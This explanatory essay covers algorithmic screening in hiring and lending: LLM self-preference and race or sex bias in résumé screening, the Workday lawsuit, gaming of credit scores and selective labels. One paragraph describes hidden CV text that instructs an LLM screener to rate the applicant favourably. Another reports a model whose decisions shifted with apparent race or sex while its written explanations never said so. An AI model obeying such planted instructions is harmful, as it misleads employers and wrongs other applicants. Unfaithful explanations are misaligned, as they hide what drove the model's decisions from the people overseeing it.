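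In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) tested whether language models favour their own writing. They took 2,245 human-written résumés from before language models were common, and had each model write a new version of the opening summary from the rest of the résumé. Each model then compared its own summary with the human one, without the rest of the résumé, and picked the stronger. The nine models included OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo, Meta's LLaMA 3.3-70B, Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-72B and DeepSeek-V3.

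The study reports a bias of 67% to 82% for these five larger models, after controlling for measurable features of the text such as length and tone. These are not the shares of comparisons that the models' own summaries won. If $p$ is the probability that a model picks its own summary, the bias is

$$p - (1 - p) = 2p - 1$$

GPT-4o had a bias of 82%, meaning that it picked its own summary 91% of the time. Smaller models showed less bias (28% for Mistral-7B), and the smallest showed none. The controls can't capture everything that makes a summary good, so the researchers also recruited 18 people to judge some of the pairs. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and LLaMA 3.3-70B consistently chose their own summaries even where the human judges preferred the human-written one.

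Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to estimate the effect on applicants. Each pool included five candidates twice, once with a human summary and once with a summary by the screening model, and the model picked four of the ten entries. Entries with the model's summary were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than those with a human summary, with the largest differences in business fields such as sales and accounting. An advantage of that size would give applicants a reason to tailor their summaries to the screening model.

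It is less clear that the models favour *their own* writing rather than model-written text in general. With the same text controls, DeepSeek-V3 had a bias of 12% against GPT-4o's summaries, but GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek-V3's summaries to its own. Measured against the human judges, none of the three models tested showed a statistically significant preference for itself over another model.

*A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reports a similar result outside hiring. It reanalysed an experiment in which five models chose between human and model-written descriptions of products, papers and films. All five chose GPT-4's product descriptions over the human ones between 77% and 95% of the time. But models chose their own text only 1.9 percentage points more often than expected from each writer's general popularity and each judge's general habits (95% interval −0.8 to 4.6). The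 experiment could probably have detected a 5-point preference for their own text, but not a 2-point one.

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) argues that much apparent self-preference comes from judges' uncertainty about which answer is better. Controlling for the judge's ability reduced the measured preference on a set of mathematics problems from 54.1% to 20% for one large model and from 30.6% to slightly below zero for a small one. On a set of multiple-choice questions, though, most of the models still showed a clear preference.

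*AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence on newer models and actual job applications. Eleven models wrote cover letters for 500 candidates across ten jobs, and nine of those models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V4 Flash, scored the applications from 1 to 10. When the screening model had only the letter, letters from the most favoured model gained 0.45 points on average and those from the least favoured lost 0.53. Adding the résumé cut the largest average gain to 0.12 points. DeepSeek V4 Flash then had the strongest preference for its own letters, at 0.22 points, while Claude Haiku 4.5 had almost none. By comparison, well-suited candidates scored 2.25 points more than moderately suited ones on their résumés alone.

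The two experiments measure different things, so these small effects can't be compared directly with the 82% bias. A forced choice between two summaries of the same career shows how consistently a model favors one kind. Even a slight bias, if it is consistent, will decide nearly every pair. Scores show how far the bias moves an applicant relative to everyone else, which is closer to what happens in a real screening. But the experiment by Pagan and colleagues included no human-written letters, so it doesn't show whether current models still give those lower scores.

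Small effects can still matter near a cut-off. In the worst pairing of letter-writing models, with the résumé included, Pagan and colleagues estimate that about two in 25 well-suited candidates fell behind weaker ones solely because of which model wrote their letters. The lowest-ranked letters came from two small models that people can run free on a laptop, so the harm would fall partly on applicants who don't pay for a better tool. The researchers trace most of the pattern to features such as readability and how closely a letter matches the wording of the job advertisement. A capable model can easily produce a close match for any candidate, so matching is a poor guide to the candidate.

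Employers can reduce this bias in simple ways. Xu and colleagues told the models to ignore whether a person or an AI had written the summary, which lowered the bias from 79% to 30% for LLaMA 3.3-70B but only from 82% to 61% for GPT-4o. Letting two small models outvote the large one lowered it to 30% or less for both. But a small model may show little bias because it judges the text poorly, and lower bias doesn't mean the panel picks better candidates.

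### Names, colleges and company descriptions

Researchers also test language models for racial bias by sending them the same résumé under different names. A name has no bearing on how well someone will do a job, but it can strongly indicate their race and sex.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, each with 24,024 pairs of applicants for entry-level US jobs. The applicants in each pair differed only in whether their name was distinctively Black or distinctively White, and the model decided whether to offer a telephone interview. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points, slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among human recruiters at large US companies. Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and four showed no significant gap. Two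 of the nine results are not significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

The results for sex were similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, and most later models favoured women. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suggest that the reversal came from changes in how developers train models after the initial stage. That is plausible, but they didn't test it, and only one of the models they tested predates the reversal.

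A null result like that of GPT-5.4-mini also applies only to the prompt that produced it. In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) began with simple prompts of this kind and added instructions not to discriminate. Gaps in interview rates were close to zero. They then kept those instructions and added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its public careers page.

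GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black over White candidates by 6 to 9 points when the prompt included Meta's details. The gap for Mistral Small 24B, an open model, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gap in any test was 12 points, and any bias the added context produced favoured Black over White candidates and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but removing it left them about the same size.

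Other changes to the prompt had effects that were hard to predict. The gap disappeared when the three commercial models had to explain their reasoning before answering, but it came back when the prompt also told them to accept only the top 10% of candidates. That test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone. For 63 résumés, Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed, but its written explanations never mentioned either.

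Removing names did not solve the problem. Karvonen and Marks added a line to anonymous résumés saying that the candidate belonged to the alumni technology network of Howard or Morehouse, which are historically Black, or of Georgetown or Emory, where most students are White. When the prompt included details about Meta, open models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. A college could also signal prestige or location, so this alone does not prove that the models had inferred race. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (2026) uses a similar technique, adding awards or roles in organisations that suit the candidate's profession but hint at race and sex.

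The evidence that race was involved comes from the remedy. A language model represents text internally as long lists of numbers, or vectors. Karvonen and Marks averaged the vectors for texts about Black and White people, and took the difference between the averages as a direction $u$ that tracks race. While the model reads a résumé, their method replaces each vector $v$ with

$$v' = v - (\langle v, u\rangle - b)\,u$$

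Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ is the position of $v$ along the race direction, and $b$ is the midpoint between the two groups. The change sets this position to $b$ for every applicant. Although the researchers found the direction using a separate synthetic dataset, the change also shrank the gap between colleges, which suggests that the models had been using college as information about race.

The edit kept gaps below 2.5 points in every test and usually below 1 point. It lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points, depending on the model. But it requires access to a model's internal workings, so an employer that rents a commercial model can't apply it. Most of the tests lacked detailed job descriptions, and they compared only Black with White candidates and men with women.

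Added context does not always favour the same groups. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) tested six open models with differently worded job advertisements. Assertive, competitive wording lowered the scores of female candidates, and coded exclusionary wording lowered the scores of non-White candidates. On a scale where 0 means no difference between groups and 1 means complete separation, the effects were about 0.31 for women and 0.65 to 0.76 for non-White candidates. The prompts labelled each candidate's group, and the study found that this label was the main cause of the effects. Real résumés seldom carry such a label, so the effects could be smaller in practice. Employers still can't assume that a model that favours a group under one prompt will favour it under another.

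### Mobley v. Workday

The largest legal dispute over stand-ins for protected traits in hiring is still far from a verdict. In 2023, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued Workday, which sells software that employers use to manage job applications. He alleged that its screening tools caused employers to reject him for more than 100 jobs. Duffy (2025) reports in *Lawsuit claims discrimination by Workday's hiring tech* that Mobley submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and was rejected at 1:50 a.m. He graduated from Morehouse, one of the colleges that Karvonen and Marks used to signal race.

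In May 2025 Judge Rita Lin let the age claim proceed provisionally as a collective action, which people over 40 could choose to join. Workday pointed out that the ruling was procedural and based on allegations rather than evidence. More than 15,000 people have since joined.

According to the law firm Duane Morris, a plaintiff who has had asthma and cancer alleges in the disability claim that the tools can infer health conditions from "proxy indicators" such as employment gaps, medical leave and patterns that suggest treatment and recovery. An employment gap might well correlate with past hiring decisions, but it could also reflect an illness from which the applicant has fully recovered.

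On 22 June 2026 Lin allowed this claim to go ahead, along with most of the disputed claims under California law. She dismissed a claim about Asian American applicants on procedural grounds (Sellers, 2026, *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*). The ruling does not endorse the theory about employment gaps. Duane Morris notes that Workday had challenged only whether the plaintiff could add the disability allegations at that stage, not whether they were sufficient.

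Workday denies all the claims. According to Sellers, the company says that its software considers only applicants' qualifications and ignores protected traits, and that it tests its products rigorously for harm to protected groups. The first part of this reply does not answer the allegation, because a tool could look only at work history, which is a job qualification, and still mark people down for gaps caused by illness. But no public evidence so far establishes that Workday's tools give any weight to gaps.

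In September 2026, the plaintiffs asked the court to let them represent much larger classes of applicants (Hoff, 2026, *Workers Look To Lock In Sweeping Workday AI Bias Class*). According to Duane Morris' *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, their experts put the disparity in rejections at more than 18 standard deviations for Black applicants and more than 15 for women. These figures make chance a very unlikely explanation, but they don't give the size of the gap, which also depends on the number of applications. If employers reject about 90% of applicants, a gap of 18 standard deviations would be about 7.6 percentage points with 10,000 applications from each of two groups, but less than 0.8 points with a million from each. The figures by themselves also don't identify the cause, which could be the software, recruiters' decisions or differences between the applicants.

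On 10 November 2026, Workday filed one response opposing the proposed classes and another asking Lin to break up the age collective. The case concerns three features: one compares a résumé's skills with a job posting, another grades how well an application fits, and the third finds past applicants for new openings. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block Group Lawsuit* (2026) reports Workday's argument that two companies built the features with different data and that each customer decides whether and how to use them. Infobae's *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA* (2026) adds Workday's claim that most customers have never used the skills comparison.

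The company also argues that there is no evidence that its AI features scored most of the people in the age collective. It says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged does not include it, and declined to give an opinion on causation. It adds that the plaintiffs describe the same rejections or silence from 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. If that is accurate, a quick rejection is weaker evidence of a biased algorithm. But comparing individual applicants' experiences can't show whether rejection rates by race, age or disability differed between the two sets of employers.

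Lin is due to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. The hearing concerns whether the applicants can sue as a group, and nobody has proved any of the allegations at trial.

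## Applicants, loan officers and lenders who adapt to the score

People who know or guess which inputs raise a score have a reason to change those inputs. Suppose a lender's old records show that applicants with at least £1,000 in the bank repay more reliably, because careful budgeters tend to keep that much. The lender makes £1,000 a condition for a loan. Some applicants learn of this and borrow from a relative for the week they apply. The lender now accepts them along with the careful budgeters, and more of its loans default. When it retrains its model on these loans, the balance predicts repayment less well, so training shifts weight to another input, which applicants also find out about. This is the adversarial form of Goodhart's law. Loan officers and lenders can also cause it, because they influence what goes into the records.

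### When a change is worth its cost

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, model the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury designs a rule for accepting or rejecting people, and Contestant may change his features in response before Jury applies it. Jury wants to classify people correctly by their original features, while Contestant wants to be accepted but weighs that against the burden of changing his features.

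Write $x$ for the features a person starts with, $x'$ for the altered ones and $c(x, x')$ for the cost of getting from one to the other. Let $f$ be 1 for acceptance and 0 for refusal, and let $v$ be what acceptance is worth to the person. He makes the change if

$$v\,[f(x') - f(x)] > c(x, x')$$

In the bank-balance example, suppose that the loan is worth £100 to every applicant and that moving money into the account costs 20p per pound. Anyone less than £500 short of the £1,000 cut-off will move money in, so people with little more than £500 of their own get loans. A lender that expects this can raise the cut-off to £1,500. Only people with more than £1,000 of their own will then reach it, and the decisions are as good as they were before anyone responded. But an applicant with £1,100 now has to spend £80 to move in the other £400.

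The repair works only if everyone faces the same cost. Suppose half the applicants have well-off relatives and pay 10p per pound, so they can move as much as £1,000. With the cut-off at £1,500, they get in with little more than £500 of their own. Raising the cut-off to £2,000 stops that, but shuts out everyone in the other half who has less than £1,500. No single cut-off is right for both halves. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) make the more general point in *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that the people whose behaviour looks best include both those who deserve acceptance and those who are good at gaming.

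The best rule can also be hard to compute. Hardt and colleagues give fast, nearly optimal methods for costs that split into two parts, one that depends on where the person starts and one that depends on where he ends up, as the cost of moving money does. No fast method is known for costs in general. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even a rule that no small adjustment would improve cannot always be found quickly, unless two classes of problems that most computer scientists believe are different are in fact the same. These results concern the worst case, which a lender with a few inputs may never face.

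### Improving, or only looking better

Some responses to a score are welcome. Cofone and Strandburg, in *Strategic Games and Algorithmic Secrecy*, call a rule gameable only if people can improve their chances without changing their underlying qualifications. By this definition, a student who studies for an exam is not gaming it, because she ends up knowing more.

The same input often allows both kinds of response. For example, a borrower who owes £1,000 on a credit card with a £2,000 limit is using 50% of the limit. If a lender's score falls as that share rises, she can improve her score by paying off £500 or by getting the limit raised to £4,000. Either change brings the share down to 25%, but raising the limit leaves her debt unchanged and gives her room to borrow more. A lender that records only the share can't tell which she did.

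A lender can't always easily tell which kind of response it is getting. Björkegren and colleagues cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for bigger digital loans was among the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile money accounts. Those savings could protect against default, or borrowers could withdraw them as soon as the loan arrives.

### Retraining and stable points

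Perdomo and colleagues named the wider problem in *Performative Prediction* (2020). A prediction is performative if using it changes the data it is about, whether through gaming, honest improvement or the decision itself. They call a model $\theta_S$ *performatively stable* if it has the lowest possible error on the population that it brings about:

$$\theta_S = \arg\min_{\theta}\; E_{z \sim D(\theta_S)}\,[\ell(z; \theta)]$$

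Here $D(\theta_S)$ is the population as it behaves when the lender uses $\theta_S$, and $\ell$ is the error on one case. Retraining on that population would return the same model, so the lender could stop retraining.

Suppose a lender forecasts a default rate $p$ for a group of borrowers and charges them more when $p$ is higher. More expensive loans are harder to repay, so the actual default rate is $6\% + 0.4p$. A first forecast of 6% leads to defaults of 8.4%. The lender retrains and forecasts 8.4%, which leads to 9.4%, and after a few more rounds the forecast and the actual rate both level off at about 10%. If the multiplier were above 1 instead of 0.4, the rate would keep rising with every round. *Performative Prediction* proves more generally that retraining converges if the population responds weakly enough to changes in the model.

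A stable model need not be a good one. An auditor would find the 10% forecast perfectly calibrated, although the price it led to causes four in every ten of the defaults. A forecast of 0% would be more accurate by the usual measure, with an average squared error of 0.06 instead of 0.09. It would still be too low, since 6% of borrowers would default, but its error would be smaller because fewer people would default. A lender that priced its loans on it would lose money, so accuracy is itself only a proxy.

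When applicants change their behaviour to suit the score, retraining the model may never produce a stable rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated three behaviours, made the most predictive one the easiest to fake, and made faking ten times easier for a random half of the people. An ordinary regression had a squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,198 once people responded to it. Retraining cut the latter error to 1,491, retraining again raised it to 4,215, and the rules were still alternating after 1,000 rounds. Each new rule looked accurate on the data used to train it. The researchers chose the settings to illustrate how severe the problem can be, so we can't infer much about any real lender from the size of the swings.

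*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (Farina and Perdomo, 2026) offers a more hopeful result for "no-regret" methods, which adjust a model continually so that its average error ends up no worse than that of the best fixed model in hindsight. These methods reach a stable state however the population responds, provided the operator may choose at random among several models. Choosing at random is awkward in lending because two identical applicants could get different answers, and the lender would have to explain the refusal to the one it turned down.

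### Lenders who stopped asking questions

In the US subprime mortgage market, which lent to people with poor credit records, lenders changed what a credit score meant. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) distinguishes two kinds of information about a borrower. Hard information is information anyone can verify, such as a credit score or the size of the loan relative to the value of the home. Soft information, such as a suspicion that the borrower is about to lose her job or that an appraiser has inflated the house's price, takes a loan officer time to collect, and the officer can't prove it to an outsider.

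A lender that keeps its loans has good reason to pay for soft information, but one that sells them to investors (*securitisation*) gains nothing from it, because the sale price depends only on hard information. As a result, among applicants with the same credit score, more borrowers who are likely to default get loans, even if nobody falsifies anything.

The share of new subprime loans that lenders securitised rose from about 30% in 1997 to almost 85% in 2006. Over the same period, credit scores and loan-to-value ratios went from explaining 3% of the variation in interest rates to almost 50%. Rajan and colleagues fitted a default model to loans made between 1997 and 2000, when securitisation was low, and applied it to later loans. The model predicted that about 6% of 2004 loans would default within 24 months, but 13.9% did. It underpredicted the default rate by 14.7 percentage points for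 2005 loans and by 25.5 points for 2006 loans. Refitting the model each year on all earlier loans reduced the 2005 and 2006 errors to 8.3 and 15.1 points.

Falling house prices, the obvious rival explanation, seem to explain only part of the error. The model was already underpredicting defaults for loans made between 2001 and 2004, while prices were rising. The researchers also gave the model the actual change in state house prices over the two years after each loan, which no forecaster could have known, and about half of the error remained. Two further checks support their account. The average error was close to zero when they used the same method to predict defaults on loans made with little paperwork about income in 1999 and 2000, before securitisation took off. From 2003 onwards, errors were larger for loans with little paperwork, where soft information matters most, than for fully documented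 loans in largely the same areas.

The evidence is weaker on how much of the remaining error is due to securitisation. The data include only the trend for the whole market, not how much each lender sold, so anything else that worsened lending standards over those years could also explain some of the error. If the account is right, this is specification gaming relative to what the investors intended. They paid for loans with certain scores, expecting the quality those scores used to indicate, but the loans they got were worse than that.

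### Loan officers who tried again

Taking discretion away from loan officers and letting a formula decide on hard information alone may not prevent such problems, because the officers may still enter the data. Berg, Puri and Rocholl (2020), in *Loan Officer Incentives, Internal Rating Models, and Default Rates*, studied almost a quarter of a million retail loan applications under such a system. The loan officers had volume-based incentives and could enter the data more than once.

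An earlier working paper by Berg, Puri and Rocholl describes two tests for manipulation. One compares applications just below the cut-off with those just above it, which should differ little except in whether they pass. The other examines how officers responded when the cut-off moved. Both tests showed that officers used repeated trials to get loans past the cut-off. Applications that took more trials were more likely to default, so the extra entries were not simply corrections of typing errors.

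Repeated trials weaken a cut-off even if no single entry is a lie. An officer may have several defensible ways to record an applicant's income, with or without overtime, say, or with rent shared or not. Suppose that each version gives a weak applicant a 30% chance of passing, independently of the others. An officer who enters one version gets 30% of such applicants through. An officer who is willing to try four gets through

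$$1 - 0.7^4 \approx 76\%$$

The formula hasn't changed, and every approved file shows a passing score.

Agarwal and Ben-David (2014) measured the effect of volume pay alone in *Do Loan Officers' Incentives Lead to Lax Lending Standards?* In a controlled experiment, a lender moved its loan officers from a fixed salary to pay by volume. Origination rates rose by 31%, loan sizes by 15% and default rates by 28%. The British examiners in Dobbie and colleagues' study, whose bonus shrank when more borrowers defaulted early, made the opposite mistake and turned away profitable customers. In both cases staff did what they were paid to do, and a better scoring model would not have fixed that problem.

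### Building the cost of manipulation into the rule

Lenders in Kenya score people on how they use their phones. An estimated 27% of Kenyan adults had a digital loan outstanding when Björkegren and colleagues ran their experiment there. The researchers cite a press report of a con artist who spent several months using 30 SIM cards to work out a lender's approval rules, then took $30,000 in a day and disappeared.

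For the experiment, 1,557 people in Nairobi installed an app that recorded more than 1,000 features of their phone use but not the content of calls or messages. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app paid people according to how it classified them. For the first few weeks the payments were flat, which showed how people normally behaved. In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 shillings for every incoming call, up to a limit. In the last phase it offered people, for example, up to 1,000 shillings if their phone use got them classified as high earners.

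The single-behaviour weeks measured the cost of manipulation. Let a rule pay $\beta$ for each unit of some behaviour, and let moving from a natural level $x$ to a new level $x^*$ cost $\tfrac{c}{2}(x^* - x)^2$. One more unit brings in $\beta$ and costs $c(x^* - x)$, so a person stops where the two are equal:

$$x^* = x + \frac{\beta}{c}$$

An ordinary regression fits $\beta$ to the natural behaviour $x$. The adjusted rule fits $\beta$ to $x + \beta/c$, the behaviour that the rule will produce. If $c$ is the same for everyone, $\beta/c$ is a constant, which the lender can subtract without losing accuracy. Accuracy falls when $c$ differs between people, as in the bank-balance example, so the adjusted rule puts less weight on behaviours where those differences matter most.

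*Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020), an earlier version of the study, reports how much people changed their behaviour in response to payments. An extra cent per text message added about 25 texts a week, while an extra cent per person called during working hours added only half a person. Outgoing communications were easier to change than incoming ones, and simple averages were easier to change than measures of how much talk time varied. Someone at the 90th percentile of gaming ability found it 2.5 times as easy to change their behaviour as someone at the 10th.

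The adjusted rules classified people more accurately on average than the standard ones. When the researchers revealed the details of the rule to participants, the standard rules performed 23% worse (standard error 5.9 points) and the adjusted rules 9.3% worse (standard error 4.2 points), so the exact size of the benefit is uncertain.

It is unclear how much of this would carry over to real lending. Before anyone had a reason to manipulate their phone use, it explained only about 2% of the variation in income and in intelligence test scores, so those rules had little accuracy to lose. Payments averaged a few dollars, about the size of a typical digital loan, and people might try harder for more. The researchers did hold focus groups to find the best tricks and discussed such methods with participants at the start, to imitate what a population learns over time. They also warn that a rule built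 on wrong assumptions about how people respond could perform much worse than an ordinary one.

### Applications that cost almost nothing to write

Employers have used cover letters tailored to the job as one signal, which worked partly because the letters took time to write.

Suppose a tailored letter takes an hour to write, and applicants value that hour at £20. The letter is worth £60 to a suitable applicant, who has a fair chance of getting the job, and £5 to an unsuitable one. Only the suitable applicant writes it, so the employer learns something from receiving it. Economists call this signalling, and Björkegren and colleagues cite Spence's 1973 account of it. If a language model cuts the cost to £1, both applicants send a tailored letter. Even if both letters are truthful, they no longer help the employer choose or the suitable applicant stand out.

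Earlier experiments showed that some screening models prefer machine-written text, so applicants may gain more from using a language model as the cost of using one falls. An employer would receive more applications, and they would be more like each other and closer to the wording of the advertisement. The employer might not notice for months that choosing applicants by their letters no longer leads to the best hires.

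An applicant can also hide text in a CV that a recruiter won't see but a language model will read, instructing the model to give a favourable rating whatever the rest of the CV contains. This takes almost no effort and has no connection with the applicant's ability. It works only if the screening tool follows instructions in the applicant's document, which is a fault in the tool. A recruiter who reads the CV would find nothing on the page to justify the high rating, but an employer that automatically rejects low-rated applicants may never look at the others closely enough to notice. These arguments are about incentives and don't show how many applicants use either tactic.

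### Whether secrecy protects a score

Companies often argue that they must keep their scoring rules secret to stop people from gaming them. Cofone and Strandburg report that credit bureaus make this argument. They also report that when the Consumers Union sought the scoring models of AIG, Liberty Mutual, Nationwide and State Farm, the insurers successfully argued that the models were trade secrets and that keeping them secret was in the public interest.

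Cofone and Strandburg think this argument is usually overblown. They argue that disclosure leads to harmful gaming only if the proxy is loosely tied to what the decision maker wants to know, people can change it with reasonable effort or expense, and the change leads to wrong decisions. The table applies these conditions to some of the inputs above.

| Input | Can applicants change it? | Does the change make them better risks or candidates? | Likely result of disclosure |
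|---|---|---|---|
| College attended years ago | No | Does not arise | No gaming |
| Share of credit limit in use | Yes, at some cost | Yes if they repay debt, no if they raise the limit | Mixed |
| Number of texts sent | Yes, cheaply | No | Harmful gaming |
| Wording of a cover letter | Yes, cheaply | No | Harmful gaming |

A lender that counts an applicant's college, as Earnest in effect did through the Cohort Default Rate, could therefore disclose this without any risk that applicants would go back and attend a different one. Such disclosure also lets people challenge a bad input. Cofone and Strandburg add that a strategic response can be good for everyone if it corrects a mistake in the algorithm's prediction.

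They also argue that complex machine-learning models are harder to game, and that people can seldom falsify the input data and so have to change the behaviour behind it. This is more convincing for credit records, which banks supply, than for a CV, which the applicant writes. In the Kenyan experiment, even the adjusted rules lost some accuracy, which suggests that disclosure does have a drawback when inputs are easy to change.

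But secrecy doesn't stop the people who do most of the damage. The con artist with the SIM cards worked out the rule without being told. The loan officers Berg and colleagues studied could keep trying until a rating passed, and the mortgage lenders knew exactly which facts investors would see. Hidden instructions in a CV can work even if the applicant doesn't know how the tool weighs qualifications. An honest person who applies once can't experiment, so secrecy mainly stops her from finding and correcting an error.

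Companies also have reasons unrelated to gaming for keeping their rules secret. Cofone and Strandburg note that a decision maker can respond to the threat of gaming either by hiding a weak proxy or by paying for a stronger one, and that hiding may serve its own interests even where society would gain from the better proxy. Before agreeing that a rule must stay secret, a regulator could ask for an estimate from Björkegren and colleagues' method, which puts a limit on how much accuracy the rule would lose if it were published, without requiring anyone to publish it first.

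## Refused applicants and later effects that the records leave out

A lender's record of a loan starts when the lender approves it and stops when the borrower repays or defaults. It doesn't show whether refused applicants would have repaid, whether other lenders refused them too, or how borrowers fared afterwards. A model can fit these records closely and still cause harm that they don't show.

### Repayment given acceptance

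Researchers use the term *selective labels* for outcomes that exist only for people whom an earlier decision accepted. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* illustrates this with bail, where a court can see how a defendant behaves before trial only if a judge has released him.

Suppose $X$ is the data a model has about an applicant, $Y^*=1$ if she would repay a loan, and $D=1$ if the lender made her one. The lender wants to know $P(Y^*=1 \mid X)$, but its records cover only people with $D=1$, so the model learns $P(Y^*=1 \mid X, D=1)$. These are equal only if, among applicants with the same $X$, whether the lender made the loan is unrelated to whether the applicant would repay it. Applicants' own choices also affect who is in the records. *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) points out that a lender sees a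 default only if the applicant took the terms on offer, and that this choice may depend on things she knows and the lender does not.

In this invented example, 1,000 people without a credit file apply for loans. Loan officers accept only the 200 who have a referral from an existing customer, and 190 of those (95%) repay. The other 800 would have repaid at a rate of 80%. The officers handle referrals by telephone, so the data don't show who had one, and a model trained on the data predicts a 95% repayment rate for anyone without a credit file. If the lender then replaces its officers with the model and accepts all 1,000, it will expect 50 defaults and get 170. Testing the model on held-back records would not reveal the problem, because those records also come from people with referrals.

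This lender will discover its error, because the defaults will show up in its books. The opposite error can last indefinitely. Suppose the lender wants a repayment rate of at least 90%, and a group it has always refused would repay at 92%. The lender has no repayment data for the group, so it can't see that the refusals are a mistake. A trial may not correct the mistake either. If the lender makes 20 loans to the group, there is a 21% chance that three or more borrowers default. The observed repayment rate is then 85% or lower, so the lender stops lending to the group and gets no more data to correct the estimate. If the trial had gone unusually well instead, the lender would have kept lending, and later loans would have brought the estimate back towards 92%.

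### Guessing the missing outcomes

Credit modellers use techniques called *reject inference* to assign outcomes to refused applicants or adjust the data to make up for their absence. *Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (2021) lists augmentation, reweighing and extrapolation among these techniques.

Extrapolation applies the pattern found among accepted applicants to the refused ones. In the referral example, it gives the 800 refused applicants a repayment rate of 95%. Self-learning then adds some of these inferred outcomes to the training data and fits the model again. The estimate looks more precise because the lender now has up to 1,000 rows instead of 200, but it is no more accurate.

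Reweighting makes each accepted applicant stand for several similar people. One in five applicants without a credit file got a loan, so each accepted applicant in this group counts five times. The 190 who repaid become 950 out of 1,000, again 95%. *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019), which calls this method augmentation, states that it assumes the probability of default does not depend on whether the lender accepted the application. The example breaks that assumption because the officers had information that the model lacks.

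Heckman's two-stage model, which the same paper lists, is meant to account for such hidden knowledge. It estimates acceptance and repayment together and allows the unrecorded influences on them to be correlated. It works best if the lender has recorded something that affected acceptance but not repayment, such as how busy the branch was that day. Lenders can also buy credit-bureau data on how refused applicants repaid other lenders. This isn't realistic for some institutions, and the data can't show how people whom every lender refused would have repaid.

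The evidence for reject inference is mixed. Kozodoi (2019), in *Shallow Self-Learning for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring*, found that an adjusted form of self-learning beat earlier methods on a real credit dataset. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, concluded that reject inference had only modest potential to improve scoring models, and that correcting how lenders evaluate those models was much more promising. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) warns that predicted outcomes for refused people can amplify existing biases.

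De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova (2018), in *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency*, argue that standard corrections often fail even when the experts had no hidden information. One reason is that if officers always refused a certain kind of applicant, the lender has no repayment outcomes for that kind to reweight. They propose using cases where experts consistently agree, which can fill some of the gaps. But officers who share a prejudice also agree consistently, so the lender needs some other reason to trust their judgment.

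A more cautious lender could calculate a range instead of a single figure. With no assumptions about the 800 refused applicants, the repayment rate for all 1,000 lies between 19% and 99%. If the lender assumes that refused applicants would repay at a rate no higher than accepted ones and at most 20 percentage points lower, the range narrows to between 79% and 95%, which includes the true rate of 83%. To narrow the range further, the lender would need new information, for example from a holdout in which it accepts some applicants at random.

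### Interviewing people to learn about them

*Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2024) studies the same problem in hiring. It uses data on 88,666 applications to a large US company for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science, from January 2016 to April 2019. The company's recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their résumés, and only about 10% of interviews led to a hire. Li and colleagues defined an applicant's quality as whether the company would hire them if it interviewed them. They say a common approach in the industry is to record every applicant who wasn't interviewed as a failure.

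They trained a model on people interviewed in 2016 and 2017, and used it in two ways to choose among later applicants. One version picked those with the highest predicted chance of being hired. The other added a bonus for uncertainty:

$$\text{score} = \hat{E}[Y \mid X] + 1.96\,B(X)$$

The bonus $B(X)$ is larger when an applicant's characteristics are rare in the training data. If $n$ of $N$ past interviewees shared a single yes-or-no characteristic, the bonus for an applicant who has it is $\sqrt{(1-n/N)/n}$. If 25 of 2,500 interviewees had studied theatre, a theatre graduate would get a bonus of about 0.20, compared with 0.02 for a characteristic that half the interviewees shared. If 100 of the 2,500 had studied theatre, the bonus would be about 0.10. The bonus therefore gives an unusual applicant a chance, but it shrinks as the company learns how people like her perform.

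Both versions chose as many applicants as the recruiters had.

| Who chose | Estimated share hired if interviewed | Black or Hispanic share of those chosen | Women's share of those chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters | 10% | 9.4% | 34% |
| Model without bonus | 32% | 4.2% | 41% |
| Model with bonus | 27% | 24.3% | 38% |

Li and colleagues retrained the model without the bonus after every 100 applicants, but it never selected applicants for the information they would add. According to MIT Sloan, an earlier draft also tested a static version.

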